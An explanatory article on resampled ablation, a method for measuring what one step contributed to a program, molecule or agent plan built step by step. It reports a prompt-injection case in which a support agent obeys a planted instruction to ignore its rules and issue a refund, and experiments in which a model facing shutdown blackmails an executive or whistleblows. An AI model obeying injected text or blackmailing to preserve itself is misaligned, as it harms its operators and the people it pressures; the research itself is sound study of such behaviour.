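# Ablating a generation step by resampling it: explaining programs, molecules and plans that are built in sequence

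## Background: models that build their output step by step, and removal as a test

Resampled ablation is a method for finding out what a single step contributed to an output that a model built in sequence. An analyst takes a finished output, such as a computer program, returns to the point just before one of its steps, and has the model choose that step again and continue to the end. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the new outputs with the original. If they do about as well, the choice at that step probably mattered little. If most of them succeed where the original failed, the step may have caused the failure, but the test can't confirm this because the model also rewrote everything after the step.

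### How a sequential generator works

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Other generators work the same way with larger pieces. A molecule generator may attach one chemical fragment at a time, and an agent, a model that acts through software tools, issues one command at a time.

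The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, set it out for chains of reasoning, and it fits code and molecules equally well. The model acts as a *policy*, written π: a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. The *prefix* is everything the policy has to go on when it chooses, that is, the prompt x and all the steps so far:

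sₜ = x ∘ a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₜ₋₁

Here ∘ joins two pieces end to end. The policy draws the step aₜ from π(· | sₜ), the prefix grows by that step, and the next draw starts from the longer prefix. The probability of a whole output of k steps is then a product with one factor per step:

P(a₁, …, aₖ | x) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₖ | sₖ)

Every factor after the t-th has aₜ in its condition. Change one step and, in principle, all the probabilities after it change too.

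The analyst decides what counts as a step. It can be a token, a line of code, a sentence, a fragment or an action, as long as the analyst removes it whole. Du and colleagues split reasoning text at blank lines. Models in their ordinary mode produced dozens of steps per answer, sometimes over a hundred, while a model in its longer "thinking" mode produced hundreds to more than a thousand.

A *rollout* is one complete continuation that the policy samples from a given prefix. Because sampling is random, two rollouts from the same prefix will usually differ. The *outcome* is the property of the finished output that the analyst measures, such as whether a program passes its tests, how strongly a molecule should bind to a protein, or whether a plan reaches its goal. Du and colleagues use the simplest kind, a score of 1 or 0 for each finished chain of reasoning. Outcomes like these exist only for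 finished output, since half a program, for example, passes no tests. To estimate how promising a prefix is, the only general method is to finish it many times and measure the outcomes.

### Code, molecules and plans

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) divides code generation into three operations: sampling the tokens, parsing them as a program, and executing the program. In a small example, the model is given a prompt for a function that adds the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and it writes `return 0 + 2`. If the step of interest is the token `0`, the prefix is the prompt and the text up to and including `return`, the later steps are `+ 2`, and the outcome is the value 2. The program runs without error, but the wrong token makes it return 2 instead of 4.

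The molecule case goes back at least to Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. They trained a policy to build a molecular graph through a sequence of actions. The reward stays at zero until the molecule is complete, and might come from a docking simulation, which estimates how well the molecule binds to a target protein. Current generators use different kinds of steps, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors*. Some write the molecule one token at a time as a SMILES string, a standard notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. Others follow a synthesis route, where each step picks a starting compound, applies a reaction template to the current molecule (sometimes with another building block),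 or stops.

Molecules raise a complication that program text does not. Bengio and colleagues stress that adding the same atoms in different orders can produce the same graph. A ring added first in one construction may therefore be added last in another, so a step's contribution is a property of a particular construction history rather than of the ring.

Plans and agent runs also include responses from the outside world. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) writes a run as a series of pairs, each consisting of an action sampled from the policy and the result a tool then returns. The prefix at any point includes the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. A user-supplied function scores the finished run between 0 and 1. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks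 up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

All three domains have hard rules, and an output that satisfies them is *valid*. Code must parse and run. Each atom in a molecule must have a permitted number of bonds. Each action in a plan must have its preconditions met, so an agent cannot refund an order that does not exist. Some generators enforce such rules as they build. Those that follow synthesis routes offer only chemically permitted operations at each step, but a policy that writes SMILES can append any token in its vocabulary, whether or not it makes sense. Validity is also a much weaker requirement than success, as `return 0 + 2` illustrates.

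### Removal as a test

Ablation means removing part of a system to learn what that part does. The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word from biology into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Ablation works best on systems that degrade gracefully. If a system fails completely whenever any part is missing, every part looks essential and the analyst learns very little.

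Much of the work on explaining individual predictions uses the same reasoning. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of an input feature and look at how the model's behaviour changes. They trace this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one. The methods differ in how they remove a feature. Some replace it with a neutral value, some average the model's output over values from a distribution, and some train a separate model without the feature.

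Their setting is a supervised model, which maps a set of features to a prediction. The method of difference has a straightforward interpretation there. Removing the age from a patient's record leaves the recorded blood pressure unchanged, because the record was complete before the model saw it and the model didn't generate any entry in response to another.

Steps in a sequence lack this independence, because the policy chose the later ones based on the earlier ones. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, contrasts an agent run with a single forward pass, the computation that turns a network's input into a prediction. In an agent run, unlike in a forward pass, later steps involve new decisions, so a step can matter almost entirely through what it led a later step to do. In the case of Shah's refund, the call that issues the money only carries out a decision made one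 step earlier, though it looks like the obvious cause.

Garg and colleagues state when an analyst could ignore the problem. Redrawing a single token and keeping every later one produces programs that follow the model's own distribution only if the later tokens are independent of the redrawn one, given the rest of the text before them. They redraw digits and operators, and found this assumption good enough there to yield useful extra programs. The assumption fails for variable names, since every later mention of a variable has to repeat its name.

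Reading the output does not seem to be a reliable substitute for the experiment. Du and colleagues describe two passages in a model's solution to a competition geometry problem that express doubt in nearly the same words. The first, about the problem setup, did not change the probability of reaching the eventual correct answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. Language models also do badly when they read agent transcripts. Shah cites a best step-level accuracy of around 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure.

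So the analyst has to intervene, and then decide what to do with the later steps. If they are left unchanged, they still reflect a step that is no longer there. Mahale rejects outright removal in agent runs because it puts the system in conditions outside its normal operation. Regenerating the later steps restores coherence, but the two cases then differ in more than one circumstance, so Mill's method no longer isolates the effect of the removed step.

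### How the idea arose

Researchers sampled replacements for parts of a classifier's input before they did so for generated text. They had tried it on image classifiers by 2017, and Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied it to text classifiers by averaging the prediction over words that the language model BERT rates as likely in the gap. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied it to text that the model itself produces. At each token of an answer from GPT-3.5, they substituted the probable alternatives and let the model finish from there. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled sentences instead of tokens. They sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence of a model's mathematical reasoning to compute its counterfactual importance, which is roughly how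 far the answers shift when a sentence with another meaning takes its place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, then argued that a single chain of reasoning cannot support causal claims, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. Work on agents soon followed. Shah redraws an agent's action from the same policy and runs the rest forward, while *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a variant that substitutes a corrected step before re-executing what follows. By October 2026 the approach was established enough that *ReplayRCA* (2026) lists four earlier replay methods and claims no novelty for re-execution. Nearly all of these measurements concern reasoning text and agent runs. The same set-up applies in principle to molecule and program generators, but few studies have tested it on them directly.

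### An example program

A toy case, small enough to work out by hand, makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the sum of the integers from 1 to n. The prompt contains the task and the function's first line, and the policy writes the rest in three steps, with invented probabilities:

- Step 1 names the accumulator, the variable that holds the running sum, and sets it to zero. The policy picks the name `total` or `s` with probability 0.5 each.
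- Step 2 writes the loop and its bound. The policy writes `range(n)`, which is wrong, with probability 0.4 and `range(n+1)`, which is right, with probability 0.6, whichever name it picked before.
- Step 3 writes the loop body and the return line. It has to use the name from step 1, so the policy has no choice left and gives the one fitting text probability 1.

On the run under study, the model produced this:

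```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0              # step 1
    for i in range(n):     # step 2
        total += i         # step 3
    return total           # step 3
```

In Python `range(n)` counts from 0 to n − 1, so the loop never adds n itself. For n = 5 the function returns 10 when it should return 15, and it fails its tests. With `range(n+1)` the count runs from 0 to n, and the extra zero does no harm. The policy can write four programs in all:

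| Name in step 1 | Bound in step 2 | Probability | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | `range(n)` | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | fail (the observed program) |
| `total` | `range(n+1)` | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | pass |
| `s` | `range(n)` | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | fail |
| `s` | `range(n+1)` | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | pass |

All four are valid in that they parse and run. Anyone who reads Python can see that the fault is in step 2 and that the accumulator's name is irrelevant, so the program is a useful check on any method meant to locate the fault.

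Crude removal fails that check. Deleting the loop line leaves its body indented, so the program no longer parses. Deleting step 1 causes an error at `total += i`, because `total` has no value. Replacing `total = 0` with `s = 0` while keeping the later lines causes the same error. In the correct program in the second row, that replacement turns a pass into a failure, which would wrongly suggest that the program's correctness depended on the choice of variable name.

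Resampling step 1 avoids the crash. If the policy now draws `s`, step 3 uses the same name in `s += i` and `return s`, and the program runs. But the policy also resamples the loop bound before step 3, and it may well get the bound right this time for reasons unrelated to the name.

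## Choosing what replaces the removed step

Something has to stand where the removed step stood, even if it is only a gap. The analyst can delete the step, put a placeholder there, insert a hand-written or transplanted substitute, have a generator fill the gap from the text on both sides, or have the policy continue from the prefix. These amount to different experiments, and the failing program from the previous section shows how far their results can diverge:

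| Replacement | For step 1, `total = 0` | For step 2, the loop line with `range(n)` |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Crashes: `total` has no value | Does not parse |
| The placeholder `pass` | Crashes: `total` has no value | Does not parse |
| The line from the program with `s` and `range(n+1)` | Crashes: `total` has no value | Passes |
| Infilling from both sides | `total = 0` again, so fails as before | Passes with probability 0.6 |
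| The policy's own continuation | Passes with probability 0.6 | Passes with probability 0.6 |

Step 2 contains the only fault. Deleting either step or replacing it with `pass` breaks the program, so neither method can locate the fault. Infilling happens to distinguish the two steps, but the policy's own continuation does not, at least on raw pass rates, because the policy redraws the loop bound whichever step is removed. The next section covers comparisons that correct for this.

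### Deletion

Deleting a step leaves every other step unchanged and requires no sampling or second model. But it breaks whatever depended on that step, as when the program crashed without `total = 0`.

Molecules written as text break in a similar way. In a SMILES string, two matching digits mark a pair of atoms that share a bond and so close a ring. For example, `C1CCCCC1` is cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms. If each character is a token, deleting the final `1` leaves `C1CCCCC`, which a chemistry parser will reject because the ring never closes. Deleting one of the middle carbons instead leaves `C1CCCC1`, the valid string for cyclopentane, a ring of five. So whether deletion gives a sensible comparison between two molecules or a syntax error depends on the token's position.

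Suppose a robot plans to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk through. Deleting the first action makes the plan fail because the robot can't unlock the door without the key. This confirms that holding the key is a precondition for unlocking the door, which was already clear from the rules, but it doesn't show whether fetching the key was a better choice than using the open side entrance.

Reasoning text tolerates deletion far better than programs or plans do, because the remaining text doesn't have to parse or be executable. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted single steps from correct solutions by four reasoning models and checked whether the remaining text still led to the right answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, only 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%) changed the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 125 of 3,042 did (4.1%).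 The highest rate for any model on either set was 8.9%, so more than 90% of the steps could be deleted individually without changing the answer.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) also tried gentler edits in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They deleted a step, replaced it with filler ("Let me think..." padded to the same length), had another model paraphrase it, or averaged its internal activations over unrelated contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these edits did not meaningfully change how often the model reached the correct answer.

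If deleting a reasoning step doesn't change the answer, the step may do nothing, or other steps may repeat its content. A single deletion can't distinguish the two cases. Zhai and colleagues' data suggest a good deal of repetition. When they cut a solution short and forced an answer, the opening step alone was typically enough in six of their eight combinations of model and problem set. The closing steps were often enough too, and for one model, QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the steps yielded the right answer every time. If either end of a solution is enough to produce the answer, deleting a single step in between can't have much effect.

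Both observations need some care. Closing steps often just state the answer, which a reader can copy. The shortest text Zhai and colleagues allowed was one step, so their measure does not distinguish a very informative opening step from a problem the model could have solved without any written reasoning.

Nikankin and colleagues dealt with both problems. They kept only questions that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when answering immediately, and they removed steps that gave the answer away. They also discarded everything after the point where the model could already answer. They then deleted steps cumulatively, accepting each deletion only if at least four of five sampled answers stayed correct and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable under the model. On average, 18% to 43% of the steps remained, depending on the model, the problem set and the order of deletion.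 Because the search was greedy, a smaller sufficient set may exist. Still, the result suggests that a majority of steps were unnecessary for the answer, while a sizeable minority look unnecessary in single deletions only because something else compensates for their absence.

Another reason for caution matters more for sequential generators. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer from whether it generated the step in vain, and they measure only whether the step is still needed. A step can lead the model to an insight and become unnecessary once the insight is written down. This may well be true of the passage in Du and colleagues' geometry example that exposed a sign error in a point's coordinates. The corrected coordinate appears later in the text, so deleting the passage might change nothing. Resampling from the point before the passage would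 reveal its effect.

In agent runs, even deleting a step changes the later ones if the agent keeps working afterwards. In experiments reported in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens from agents' histories as they worked cut the total input to the model by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%. Small gaps changed which tools the agent called, what results came back and when it stopped, an effect the paper calls trajectory amplification. An analyst who deletes from a live history therefore gets all the side effects of regeneration, and starts it from a prefix that the policy would not have produced.

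Deletion is the right choice when the question is about the finished text and the format tolerates gaps. It also works well for removing many steps together. Nikankin and colleagues chose it partly because a set of substitutes has its own effects, which the analyst would have to separate from the effects of the missing steps. For code and molecules, deletion is mostly useful for testing whether later steps depend on the removed one. Programs usually define a variable once, so they lack the repetition that helps reasoning text make sense when a step is missing.

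### A placeholder

A placeholder keeps the removed step's position occupied. In Python, `pass` does nothing and can stand anywhere a simple statement can. This keeps the program grammatical in some places, but `pass` can't replace the loop line, because the indented body below it needs a header. A placeholder also never supplies a missing result. If `pass` replaces `total = 0`, the program parses and then crashes at the same line as before. A placeholder works when the rest can do without the removed step, such as a line that prints a progress message, or an action in a plan that a robot could replace by waiting.

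Unlike interpreters, learned models react to a placeholder even when it is supposed to mean nothing. In 2020 work on text classifiers by Kim and colleagues, a classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, lowered this to 0.890. The comma's meaning is unlikely to account for a drop that large. More likely, padding had almost never appeared in the middle of a sentence in the classifier's training data, and models tend to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

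The distortion was systematic across 500 explanations. Words that human annotators had labelled neutral received an average importance of 0.175 when the placeholder replaced them, compared with 0.053 when plausible words did. On a separate accuracy measure, the token for unknown words did little better than padding, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one placeholder.

Molecular property predictors are often graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages along the bonds between atoms. The equivalent for these networks is feature zeroing, which sets the numbers describing an atom to zero but leaves the atom and its bonds in the graph. The result corresponds to no real molecule. Zeroing also hides less than it appears to, because the size and shape of the masked part remain visible to the network.

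### A hand-written or transplanted step

The analyst can best test a specific suspicion by deciding exactly what the new step means. For example, replacing `range(n)` with `range(n+1)` in the failing program makes it succeed. Nothing else has changed, so Mill's method of difference applies in its original form. *CausalFlow* uses corrected steps in agent runs for much the same reason, although it reruns the later steps.

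Even a good step can also fail when transplanted because it doesn't fit its new context. The line `s = 0` works in the program it came from but crashes this one. The mismatch is harder to see in text, where a transplanted sentence will be grammatical but may not belong in the argument.

Macar and colleagues call an intervention *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it, and *off-policy* otherwise. This doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The hand-written `range(n+1)` is on-policy because the example policy generates it 60% of the time.

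They tested whether the distinction matters in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing the executive. A related scenario involved whistleblowing. The experimenters inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were written by hand, taken from other models' reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning, as judged by a sentence-similarity score.

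The off-policy sentences barely moved the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some target meanings they eliminated the behaviour completely. Positions chosen at random gave a similar pattern to the most influential positions. The experimenters also compared the reasoning just before and just after each insertion, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it and carried on, or changed its plan. They repeated this part on mathematics problems:

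| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: maths | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Plan shift: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
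| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But it changed its plan only slightly more often, and most of the difference came from cases where it acknowledged the sentence without acting on it. These local effects are weaker evidence for on-policy replacement than the final outcomes are. On mathematics, however, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and hand-written ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context. If so, code might behave more like mathematics, since a corrected loop bound is correct whoever wrote it. The experiment did not include code, so this is a guess.

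The comparison may also confound a sentence's probability with its relevance. Hand-written sentences tended to be generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to a speculation just before it about who might have the executive's passcode. Part of its advantage could come from that relevance, in addition to its probability. A further experiment partly supports this reading. An automated agent wrote sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones, so high token-by-token probability was apparently not enough.

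### Infilling from both sides

An infilling generator reads what comes before and after the gap and proposes something that fits. It keeps all the surrounding material and usually restores coherence. Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalization, is the standard version for text classifiers. It weights the prediction for each replacement word by the probability that BERT gives the word in that position:

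p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with w in position i) × p(w | the other words)

Here y is the predicted class and the sum runs over the replacement words w. In the example sentence, replacing the comma with "a" leaves the probability of a positive review at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. To save computation, the method skips words with a likelihood below 0.00001.

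*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to molecules by removing a fragment and sampling replacements that fit the remaining atoms. It uses two generators. CReM takes fragments from a database of known compounds, using only those that occur there next to the same arrangement of atoms. DiffLinker, a diffusion model, generates the atoms of a connecting piece in three dimensions.

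Their test of whether masking really hides a fragment is clever. They collected molecules that share a substructure and differ elsewhere. For each substructure they chose the pair for which a neural network predicted the most different solubilities, and then masked everything the two molecules did not have in common. If the masking hides the differing parts completely, only the shared part is left to inform the prediction, and the network should predict the same value for both. Any remaining gap is a sign that information has leaked through. The average gaps were as follows:

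| | One attachment point | Several attachment points | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
| Feature zeroing | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| CReM fragments | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| Pairs with valid CReM output | 88% | 53% | 65% |

Sampled fragments did better than the placeholder in every column, though only narrowly in the last, where DiffLinker did best. CReM still leaves more than half of the original gap in every case. Feature zeroing can process any molecule, but CReM produced valid molecules for only 53% of the pairs with several attachment points. If the CReM averages cover only the pairs that worked, some of its advantage could come from excluding harder pairs.

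Leakage can also make a bad masking method look good. In another test, Janisiów and colleagues used the explanation method Grad-CAM to pick out influential atoms, masked them, and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction. Feature zeroing scored 76% to 84%, and CReM scored 63% to 76%. They warn that zeroing's higher score may be inflated because it leaves the graph's structure in place.

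A sampled fragment still leaks information about the original because the retained context depends on what was removed. The attachment points show where the original was connected and how many bonds it had. DiffLinker's replacements fill a similar amount of space between the remaining pieces, so they also roughly preserve the original's size. Some of the remaining gap in the test may be noise from the limited number of sampled fragments.

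Leakage is worse in a sequential output, because the policy wrote the later steps in response to the removed one. Bayes' rule shows exactly what an ideal infilling generator would do:

P(aₜ | sₜ, later steps) ∝ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(later steps | sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies the probability that the policy gives each candidate step by the probability that the policy then writes the later steps. For step 1 of the example program, `total` scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, where 0.4 is the probability that the policy goes on to write `range(n)` and then the lines with `total`. The name `s` scores 0.5 × 0 = 0, because the policy never writes `total += i` after choosing `s`. The infilling generator therefore always restores `total = 0`, and the analyst measures no effect. For step 2, infilling works well because nothing in the later text depends on the bound, so the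 two options keep their original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

The zero for step 1 is harmless here because the name doesn't affect the tests, but a choice that ruined the program would also have scored zero. Suppose the policy had set the accumulator to 1 and then added a comment explaining why it starts at 1. An infilling generator that reads the comment would probably write 1 again, so the step would appear to have no influence.

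Infilling is therefore a good choice when the later steps do not depend on the removed one, which is the condition Garg and colleagues set for redrawing single tokens. It also suits questions about a finished object. A chemist who asks how a different group at one position would affect a molecule's solubility wants the rest of the molecule to stay the same. The order in which the molecule was built does not affect its solubility.

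### Plausible replacements and features the model never uses

Sampling plausible values has a drawback that has divided researchers working on feature attribution, the field that assigns parts of a prediction to parts of the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, set out the dispute for Shapley values. These come from game theory and credit each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. Calculating them requires the expected prediction when the model knows only a set S of features. There are two common definitions:

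- conditional: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones;
- interventional: E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], which sets the known features by force and draws the missing ones without regard to them.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. The interventional version gives BMI no credit because the model doesn't use it. The conditional version gives it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. Critics of the conditional version regard this as a plain error. Its defenders reply that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible people, such as someone with a very large waist and a very low BMI, and that the model's behaviour on such inputs is not worth explaining.

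Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application. For rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change, interventional values were much more useful, because altering the features they ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default faster. For finding the genes behind a simulated drug response, conditional values recovered more of the true causes from a model that had picked a few genes out of correlated groups. Neither result is very surprising, since the better method in each case computes the quantity that the task requires, which rather supports their conclusion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still describe the choice in the same terms. The two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and every attribution method makes assumptions.

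The dispute arises only when more than one feature is missing. If an analyst removes one feature that the model does not use and keeps all the others, the prediction cannot change, whatever values the analyst draws. BMI gets credit only when waist circumference is also missing, because BMI then helps to guess it. Kim and colleagues mostly average over one word at a time, which avoids this problem. Resampling a step in a sequence looks much less safe, because every later step is missing too.

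A generator escapes most of the difficulty, however. BMI and waist circumference are correlated because both reflect the same body, and neither entry in the record produced the other. Later steps in a generated sequence are related to an earlier one because the policy read it. The policy chose that earlier step using only the prefix and chance, and the analyst keeps the prefix fixed, so no hidden common cause can link the step to what follows. It makes no difference whether the policy happened to choose aₜ or the analyst forced it:

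P(later steps | sₜ, aₜ) = P(later steps | sₜ, do(aₜ))

Conditional and interventional removal coincide here. They come apart again as soon as the replacement depends on later text, as it does in infilling.

One form of the BMI problem remains. The policy might sometimes write the comment `# include n` above the loop and then nearly always get the bound right. Python ignores comments, so deleting this one from the finished program doesn't change how it runs. Resampling it would lower the pass rate, and the analyst would correctly conclude that the comment helped. Both results are true, because deletion tests the comment's effect on how the finished program runs, while resampling tests its effect on how the model writes the program. An explanation that doesn't specify which effect it means will mislead some readers.

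### The model's own continuation

A classifier doesn't model which inputs are likely, so Kim and colleagues had to use BERT, and Janisiów and colleagues needed a fragment database or a diffusion model. Any error in the external model becomes an error in the explanation. A sequential generator already provides the required distribution. Its policy π(· | sₜ) is the exact probability of each next step given the past, under whatever sampling settings the analyst uses, so the analyst needs no second model.

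Continuing from the prefix keeps every step before the removed one. The policy generates the replacement and all later steps, so the replacement is on-policy and the later steps fit it. However, this discards all the original later steps. The analyst can restore them and hold them fixed to look for a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through them, but that is a separate question and brings back the mismatches described above.

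Coherence does not guarantee validity either. A policy that writes SMILES strings can leave a ring open on its second attempt, as it can on its first. Masks that forbid invalid steps can prevent this, but they also change the policy's distribution, and resampling is attractive because it draws from that distribution.

Resampling can also bring back the removed step. In the example, the policy picks `total` again half of the time. In longer text, it may choose a different sentence but return to the same idea a paragraph later, which is why Macar and colleagues devised the resilience and counterfactual++ importance measures.

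The opposite case, in which resampling shows no effect for a necessary step, is easier to overlook. Step 3 of the example adds each number to the running sum and returns the result, so the program is useless without it. But the policy gives that step probability 1 once the earlier steps are in place, so resampling reproduces it every time. Resampling measures what the policy's choice contributed, which is nothing here because the policy had only one option. Deleting the step would show that the program doesn't work without it.

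## Defining the score: which two sets of rollouts are compared

Raw pass rates do not distinguish the harmless variable name from the faulty loop bound in the example program. The score therefore compares the rollouts in which the step is resampled with a second set that keeps the step and resamples only what follows it. Because the policy generates the later steps afresh in both sets, any difference between them, apart from sampling noise, comes from the step, including its effect on the later steps.

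Published scores differ in how they summarise the outcomes of the two sets, and in whether they include rollouts where the policy picks the same step again. Either choice can change which step looks responsible.

### Value and advantage

Du and colleagues take their score from reinforcement learning. Let r be the outcome of a finished output, in the simplest case 1 or 0. They define three quantities:

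- the value of a prefix, V(s) = E[r | s], which is the average outcome when the policy continues from s;
- the Q-value, Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a], which is the average outcome when the output continues with step a and the policy takes over after that;
- the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the outcome is 1 or 0, V and Q are probabilities. A positive advantage means that step a made the outcome more likely than it was on average from that prefix. V, Q and the advantage all depend on the policy, so the same line of code can have a different advantage when a stronger model writes it.

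Rollouts estimate these averages as follows:

1. Split the output into steps and fix the outcome.
2. Sample N rollouts from the prefix sₜ, before the step. Their mean outcome estimates V(sₜ).
3. Append the observed step aₜ and sample M rollouts from the longer prefix. Their mean outcome estimates Q(sₜ, aₜ).
4. Subtract the first mean from the second.

Appending aₜ to the prefix sₜ gives the prefix before the next step, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁). The same batch of rollouts can therefore be used as the set that keeps step t and the set that removes step t+1. An output of k steps needs k batches, plus one scoring of the finished output.

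This estimate of Q was used to train a generator before it was used for explanation. *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery* (2017) describes a generator that writes SMILES strings one character at a time. To evaluate a partial string, the method completes it N times with the generator's own policy and averages the rewards. In one case, the reward was the predicted probability that the molecule is active at the dopamine D2 receptor.

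Advantages along a run have a convenient property. Writing each one as a difference of values makes the intermediate terms cancel:

A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(sₖ, aₖ) = [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [r − V(sₖ)] = r − V(s₁)

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove the general version and interpret a run's result as the policy's average result plus the variations caused by individual actions. The advantages therefore divide up only the difference between the actual and expected results. If a policy fails a programming task 95% of the time, a failed program leaves a shortfall of only 0.05 to divide among its steps.

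The sum is exact only when the policy is the sole source of randomness. Pan and Schölkopf give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. The winner's numbers had no better chance than the loser's, so choosing them had zero advantage and the prize came from the draw. For each random response of the environment, they add a luck term, which is the value of the situation that arose minus the average value of those that could have arisen. Code and molecule generators seldom need this term, but an agent needs it if its tools can return different results for the same command.

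The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which documents a language model, uses the same cancellation to find influential tokens with less computation. Its search compares the success rates at the two ends of a stretch of text. If they differ by more than a threshold, the search splits the stretch and repeats the comparison, down to single tokens. The search can miss a token that raises the success rate if another token in the same stretch lowers it by as much. It is certain to find every influential token only when the success rate is nearly monotonic.

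This is also one of the few large applications to code. The phi-4 developers used a test suite to decide whether a completed program was correct, and the resulting training data included about 16,000 Python examples and 22,000 in other programming languages. They aimed to train the model to make better choices, and they don't report which parts of a program tended to matter.

They found that the tokens with large effects were often not mistakes, which matters to anyone who uses advantages to look for bugs. In one algebra problem, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn was as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeded more reliably after it chose to cross-multiply. A step with a strongly negative advantage may be correct but lead to later steps that the model tends to get wrong.

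Suppose the outcome in the example program is failure, so r = 1 for the observed run. Before step 1 the chance of failure is 0.4. After `total = 0` it is still 0.4, so step 1 has an advantage of 0. Writing `range(n)` raises it to 1, which gives step 2 an advantage of 0.6. Failure is already certain before step 3 and stays certain after it, so step 3 has an advantage of 0. The three advantages sum to 0.6, which equals r minus the initial chance of failure, as required. If the outcome is passing instead, step 2 scores −0.6 and is still identified as the fault because it is the only step with a nonzero score.

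### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Many outcomes have more than two possible values. A maths problem can attract a dozen different wrong answers, and a program can return the wrong number in many ways. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of final answers with and without a sentence. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and R is

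D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / R(x))

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. It is zero if P and R are identical and grows as P gives more weight to answers that R makes rare. Their *resampling importance* puts the answers after resampling in the place of P and the answers with the sentence kept in the place of R. Their *counterfactual importance* is the same quantity with a filter: among the resampled rollouts, it counts only those whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original.

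They tested the measure on DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems, picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. They sampled 100 rollouts per sentence and excluded from the analysis everything after the point where more than 98% of the rollouts gave the same answer. A language model sorted the sentences into types such as planning, recalling facts, computing, and managing uncertainty, which includes expressing doubt and backtracking.

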